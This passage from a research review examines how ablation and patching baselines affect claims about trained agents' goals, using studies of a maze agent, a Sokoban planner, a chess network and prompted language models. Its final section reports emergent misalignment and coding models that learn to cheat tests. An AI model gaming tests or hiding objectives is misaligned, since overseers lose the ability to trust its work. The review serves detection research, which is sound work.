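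Mini and colleagues applied both kinds of resampling to 11 channels in 200 mazes. They measured the agent's most likely action at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the top-right corner, where the cheese had been in training. That action changed in 40% of mazes when the activations came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when they came from a maze with the cheese in the same place.

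| Same-goal resampling | Different-goal resampling | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Agent pursues the new goal | The component carries the goal and the agent uses it |
| No change | No change | The agent doesn't use the component, or a backup or stronger objective hides its effect |
| Behaviour changes | Behaviour changes about as often | The component carries something else, or the replacement damages the agent |

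The maze result lies between the first and last rows. The 11% probably reflects other information in the channels, damage from the replacement, or both. The 40% is also hard to interpret on its own, because moving the cheese may leave the best next move unchanged. If no action is optimal for both goals, as in the pairs that Arghal and colleagues used, a component that fully controls a competent agent's goal should change the action every time.

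Arghal and colleagues used a slightly different control, in which the patch should leave the optimal action unchanged. This shows whether patching damages the agent, but it could miss a change of goal if the same move is optimal for both goals. Resampling across layouts with the same goal is a stricter test of whether the component carries only the goal.

A component might also encode the next action rather than the goal. To distinguish the two, the researcher can transplant its activation into a layout where reaching the same goal requires a different first move, such as a level where a wall forces the agent to go left first to reach a coin on the right. Sen Sharma and colleagues used this idea to search for goal-carrying heads by transplanting activations between programming languages, where the same operation needs different code.

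Finally, the researcher should patch in both directions, because each direction can miss components that the other finds.

### Situations where objectives disagree

If the pairs move only the coin, the researcher can't distinguish an agent that heads for the wall from one that just goes right. The researcher needs to vary the positions of both the coin and the wall.

| Coin | End wall | Coin-seeking agent | Wall-seeking agent | Agent that always goes right |
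|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Left | Right | Left | Right | Right |
| Right | Left | Right | Left | Right |
| Left | Left | Left | Left | Right |

Any two of these agents disagree in two of the four situations. Running the ablation tests in those situations would show which objective controls the agent after each replacement, and would make it harder to mistake a fixed drive for coin-following.

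Langosco and colleagues used a conflict of this type in a behavioural test. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it was mostly following colour. One conflict may not be enough, because an agent's choice can depend on the circumstances. The agent choosing between the cheese and the corner was more likely to choose the cheese when it was close.

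*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes another behavioural test, which checks whether an agent would change its policy if it were guaranteed the outcome it supposedly wants. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of a CoinRun agent, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. The test requires no replacement values, so it is a useful check on an ablation result.

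### The floor and the worst case

A score for pursuing a goal also needs a suitable floor. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it, so 0% of coins is too low. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right collected 59.13% of coins placed elsewhere. A program that only moved and jumped to the right collected 55.50%. With that program as the floor, the agent scores (59.13 − 55.50) / (100 − 55.50), or about 8%, compared with about 59% if the floor were 0%.

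The simple program may also be worse at avoiding obstacles, so even the 8% could partly reflect skill. Langosco and colleagues used a better baseline. They estimated how often an agent would hit the coin if the coin were invisible to it. Even their agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it slightly less often than such an agent would, so they may have had a weak attraction to the coin as well as a stronger one to the right. The preference of 3 + s has the same form.

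Researchers should report both the average score and the worst score across groups of situations they chose in advance, such as each combination of coin and wall positions. The score for the worst single state would often reflect chance, while a group with enough examples can reveal a consistent failure. Researchers should also put rare situations in their own groups and oversample them, because an objective active in 1% of states will otherwise contribute only a handful of examples.

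### Matching the baseline to the claim

| Claim | Suitable baseline | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A component encodes the goal | No replacement value. Compare a probe with chance on situations that differ only in the goal. | Whether the agent uses the information, or whether it has an objective that never varies |
| The agent uses the component | Activations from paired situations with a different goal, with the effect of same-goal resampling as the floor | What the agent would do without a goal. A component with a backup may look unused. |
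| The component suffices to direct behaviour | The goal's activation transplanted into a new layout, with the floor set by how often the agent would act that way anyway | Whether the agent needs the component, or how much fixed drives and constants help it |
| No other objective contributes | No single baseline. Ablate the goal components and their backups together, use situations where objectives disagree, and add zeros with separate scores for skill and goal. | That the agent has no objective outside the situations tested, or none that the ablations disabled along with its skills |

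## What interventions on trained agents have shown, and with which baseline

Experiments on trained agents have tested parts of these claims, each with its own baseline. Three of the most detailed studies examine networks that play games. One is about a goal in a maze, one mainly about a plan in the box-pushing game Sokoban, and one about a skill in chess.

### The maze agent's cheese channels

Mini and colleagues studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained in mazes with cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent reaches it in some mazes and goes to the top-right corner in others. Always predicting that the agent will reach the cheese is right 71.4% of the time. Predicting from three distances in the maze is right 82.4% of the time, so the agent's choice depends partly on the layout.

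The resampling test described earlier involved 11 of the 128 channels halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues picked out the 11 by eye because they mark the position of the cheese.

They also ran a broader version of that test on 30 mazes. This time they measured the average change in the agent's action probabilities over every open square, and added a control with 11 other channels picked at random.

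| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Resampling the cheese channels from mazes with the cheese in the same place should ideally change nothing. Here it caused 70% as much change as resampling from any maze. In the earlier test, at the fork between cheese and corner, the figure was 28% (11% of mazes against 40%). The difference probably comes from where in the maze the change was measured. At most squares, the routes to the cheese and the corner may start with the same move, so the cheese's position matters little, but any damage from the replacement still adds to the measured change.

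The random channels showed no sign of carrying the cheese's position, so the 11 channels seem special. But the broader test gives much weaker support for the claim that these 11 affect behaviour mainly through the cheese. Mini and colleagues acknowledge the results are weaker than they expected, and suggest they may have picked channels with unusually large effects on the agent's actions.

Replacing the channels' activations with their averages could have given a misleading result. The cheese is always near the top-right corner in the training mazes, so average activations from those mazes would signal cheese in that area. If the agent then went to the corner, it might be following the averaged signal, or it might have lost the cheese signal and gone there because it is attracted to the corner anyway. Setting the activations to zero would come closer to hiding the cheese, provided that the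 channels are normally near zero where there is no cheese.

Mini and colleagues also removed the cheese and tried to steer the agent to a chosen position by setting one activation in one channel, at that position, to 5.5. Their score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the right action at each step along the direct path. In 13 × 13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

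These scores make the edits look more effective than they are. An agent that takes the right action with a probability of 0.695 at every step has only about a 3% chance of following a 10-step path without a mistake. An unedited agent also scores above 0, because it takes some of the same steps on its way to the corner. The edits raised the score above the unedited agent's at every distance from the route to the corner. However, Mini and colleagues tuned the size of the edits to get a strong effect, so the result shows what the channels can do under favourable conditions, much as optimal ablation does.

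Moving the real cheese redirected the agent better than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese. The competing goal, reaching the corner, is even less well understood. Mini and colleagues strengthened the agent's attraction to the corner by adding a vector to its activations, but subtracting the same vector did not weaken the attraction.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

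In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that plays the game and carries a hidden state from one step to the next. They labelled 59 of its 96 hidden channels as path channels, which mark where a box or the player will later move in a particular direction. The other 37 include channels that mark the targets, channels for the next action and 21 they could not interpret.

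To test these labels, researchers set the stored values of chosen channels to zero and let the network recompute them from its current observations. This erases the channels' memory but keeps whatever the network can work out from those observations.

| Channels whose memory they erased | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
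| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The comparison between equal numbers of channels is good evidence that the path channels hold most of the memory the network needs for planning. Zero also seems a less arbitrary baseline here than in most networks, because recurrent networks usually start an episode with their memory set to zero. Still, this network would rarely have been in a state where some channels were zero and the rest were not.

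The experiment provides little evidence about the agent's goal. The 37 other channels include those that mark the targets, and the network can restore that information immediately because its input includes the targets at every step. The small fall in solve rate for this group therefore doesn't mean that the targets' positions are unimportant. The solve rate also can't distinguish an agent that has lost its plan from one that is pursuing something else.

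In a different experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the entire hidden state with its average, and the network could not solve any level. Replacing the cell state, a second kind of memory, with its average lowered the solve rate by 21%. These figures can't be compared with the results for zeros, because the experiments replaced different parts of the network in different ways. Showing whether the choice of baseline matters would require comparing path channels with other channels under both zeros and averages.

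Resampling would insert a plan made for another level, which would test whether the network follows a stored plan that doesn't fit the current level's walls. Taufeeque and colleagues did something similar when they edited channels to make the agent take a different action. Over 10,000 steps, this worked 88.1% of the time with the box and player channels and about 99% with the channels for the next action. These edits show how the rest of the network uses the channels, which zeroing them can't show.

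The paper's most direct evidence about what the agent values comes from a level with two routes for a box, 13 and 7 squares long. The researchers wrote all but two squares of each route into the agent's hidden state, and the agent chose the longer route. When they left out three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter, it chose the shorter.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent prefers the plan it can complete first, even though training penalised every extra step. They describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The evidence for internal planning is strong, but the evidence about the goal is much weaker, because it comes from a level built for the purpose and concerns only how the agent chooses between routes to a target.

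They also can't yet explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes its plan.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search to test whether the network itself had learned to look ahead. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a much smaller network does not.

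For each puzzle, they chose a corrupted position to supply the replacement activations:

1. Make a few hundred altered positions by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece.
2. Keep those in which the large network gives the original best move a probability below 10%.
3. Discard those in which the small network also becomes much less likely to choose that move, or in which the player's position becomes much better.
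4. Use the remaining position that changes the small network's predictions least.

An alteration that matters only to the stronger network is more likely to matter because of something several moves ahead. Jenner and colleagues then copied activations from the corrupted position into the run on the original position, one square at a time. In layer 10, they replaced the activations on the square where the player's next move would land, after the opponent's reply. This lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among squares with no obvious role averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

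A randomly chosen position would have been a poor source of replacements because it would differ from the original on much of the board, so replacing almost any square might do damage. But because of the selection, 1.88 is an average over positions where a small change alters the best move, and it doesn't measure how much look-ahead contributes to ordinary play. The small network may also miss patterns that have nothing to do with looking ahead.

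In another experiment, Jenner and colleagues used zero as the baseline. One attention head often moves information from the square where the player's second move lands to the square where the first move lands. Setting this single attention weight to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. However, in the 17% of puzzles where the first move and the opponent's reply land on different squares, zeroing the other weights had the larger effect.

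Zeroing an attention weight has a clear meaning, because it stops the head from moving anything between the two squares. Zeroing a whole head's output is easier to get wrong, because it isolates that head only if done before the network mixes the heads' outputs. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared zeroing before and after this mixing. The two sets of results were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

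These experiments show that the network uses information about future moves in some difficult positions, but not that it compares several lines of play or always chooses the move that seems best when looking ahead.

### When another preference overrides look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues excluded puzzles that the network got wrong, so they could not see whether something else sometimes overrides the network's look-ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an earlier layer favoured the right move but the final output did not.

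In these puzzles, the same interventions had similar but somewhat smaller effects. The look-ahead mechanism still worked, but the network usually played a quieter move instead of a forcing one, such as a check or a capture. The search that produces the network's training targets would have favored the right move in 99.4% of these puzzles, so faulty targets can't explain the mistakes.

The discovery itself depends on a baseline. Sandmann and colleagues find the move a layer favours by zeroing everything that later layers would add and reading off the resulting move. This removes any constant push that those layers give towards safe play. Replacing the later layers' contributions with their averages would keep such a push, so the correct move might stay hidden, as the fixed tendency to go right does in the coin example. If the push varies with the position, averages would remove some of it,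 and the correct move might reappear.

Replacing the output of the network's last MLP block with its average could help distinguish these cases. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the network still favours the right move until that block, so the experiment would show whether a constant output is enough to make it stop favouring the move.

Sandmann and colleagues tested their explanation by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations. Their vector makes the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a broader set of puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, while random vectors had a much smaller effect. But with the vector added, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The vector therefore seems to do more than stop later layers from overriding a solution, so the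 71.7% may overstate how many failures this override explains.

A preference for safe play could be an objective or just a habit that usually works. Either way, finding a mechanism that computes the best move did not rule out that something else controlled the choice.

### Goals that a prompt gives to a language model

In the coding study described earlier, Sen Sharma and colleagues stopped attention heads from reading the next sub-task by letting them read only the first token of the prompt. The heads still add an output based on that token, so the intervention is closer to replacing their outputs with a constant than to zeroing them, and it probably disturbs the model less than zeroing would.

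They also took two prompts with the same completed sub-tasks but different remaining ones, and gave the broader set of 250 heads the other prompt's representation of the task list. The model then wrote code for the other prompt's sub-task in about 94% of cases, even when the prompts used different programming languages. This is strong evidence that the model uses what these heads read to choose its next step.

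A test of how the model tracks its progress was less successful. Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the signals that determine what the heads look for with signals from a run that had completed one more sub-task. The model skipped ahead as predicted in about 57% of cases, compared with about 3% when the replacement was made in randomly chosen heads, so a large part of the selection process remains unexplained.

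The way they found the original 122 heads may also inflate some results. They trained a mask to pick heads whose outputs would carry a task from one program into another, so success in similar transplants partly reflects that training. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes the related point that the measured effects of interventions on learned directions depend on the objective used to train those directions. It uses the effect of replacing the whole hidden state as a reference.

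Arghal and colleagues got a very different result when they patched their grid-walking agent's activations between paired grids at three representative layers. Patching a single layer never changed the agent's action in 456 runs, while patching all layers together always did. In their same-action control, patching left the action unchanged in all 144 runs.

This doesn't show that the individual layers carry no goal information. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that their model repeatedly reads its task from the prompt. If the grid agent does the same, later layers could restore the original goal after a patch. A patch could also change the action probabilities without changing the most likely action, so measuring those probabilities would be a more sensitive test. Patching all layers successfully does little to locate the goal, because it replaces so much of the original run with the other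 run.

Both studies state the goal in the prompt, so they test how a model carries out an assigned task. They do not show what objectives it may have acquired in training.

### Misaligned models and hidden objectives

None of the studies examined here ablated or patched a model trained to hide an objective. The closest evidence comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful material, such as risky financial advice, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

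*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes earlier experiments that removed one direction from a misaligned model's activations. The direction was the misaligned model's average activations minus the original model's. Removing it at every layer reduced misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, while removing it at layer 24 alone reduced them to 4%. Removing it only from the changes that the harmful training had added reduced them to 13%.

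Removing a direction is a form of zero ablation, because it sets the activation's component along that direction to zero. The original model's average along the direction may not be zero, so this could remove something the model had before the harmful training. Replacing the component with the original model's average would better test whether the change made by that training caused the misalignment. The results also concern a tendency to give harmful answers, which the model did not hide and which need not come from a single objective.

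*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trains coding models with tests that they can cheat, then adds or removes directions associated with particular concepts. It measures cheating separately from coding ability, which could help distinguish a fall in cheating from a loss of skill. It tunes the strength of the intervention on separate validation examples, so that strength is another part of the baseline to report.

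### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares several replacement values on the same claim about an agent's objective. We therefore do not know whether the large disagreements between baselines in language-model circuits also occur in studies of goals. We also do not know how often averages and zeros would rank two explanations of a trained agent in opposite orders, as they do in the coin example.

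The maze agent would be a good test case, because its code is public and researchers already know that it has a competing tendency to go to the corner. They could replace the activations of the 11 cheese channels in turn with zeros, averages over the training mazes, averages over mazes with the cheese anywhere, and activations from single mazes. For each replacement, they could record whether the agent reaches the cheese, goes to the corner or gets lost.

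If the agent goes to the corner with every baseline except the average over the training mazes, that average is probably distorting the result. If it gets lost only when the channels are set to zero, the channels probably also supply a constant that the agent needs to find its way. To test the attraction itself, researchers would first have to find the components that produce it.
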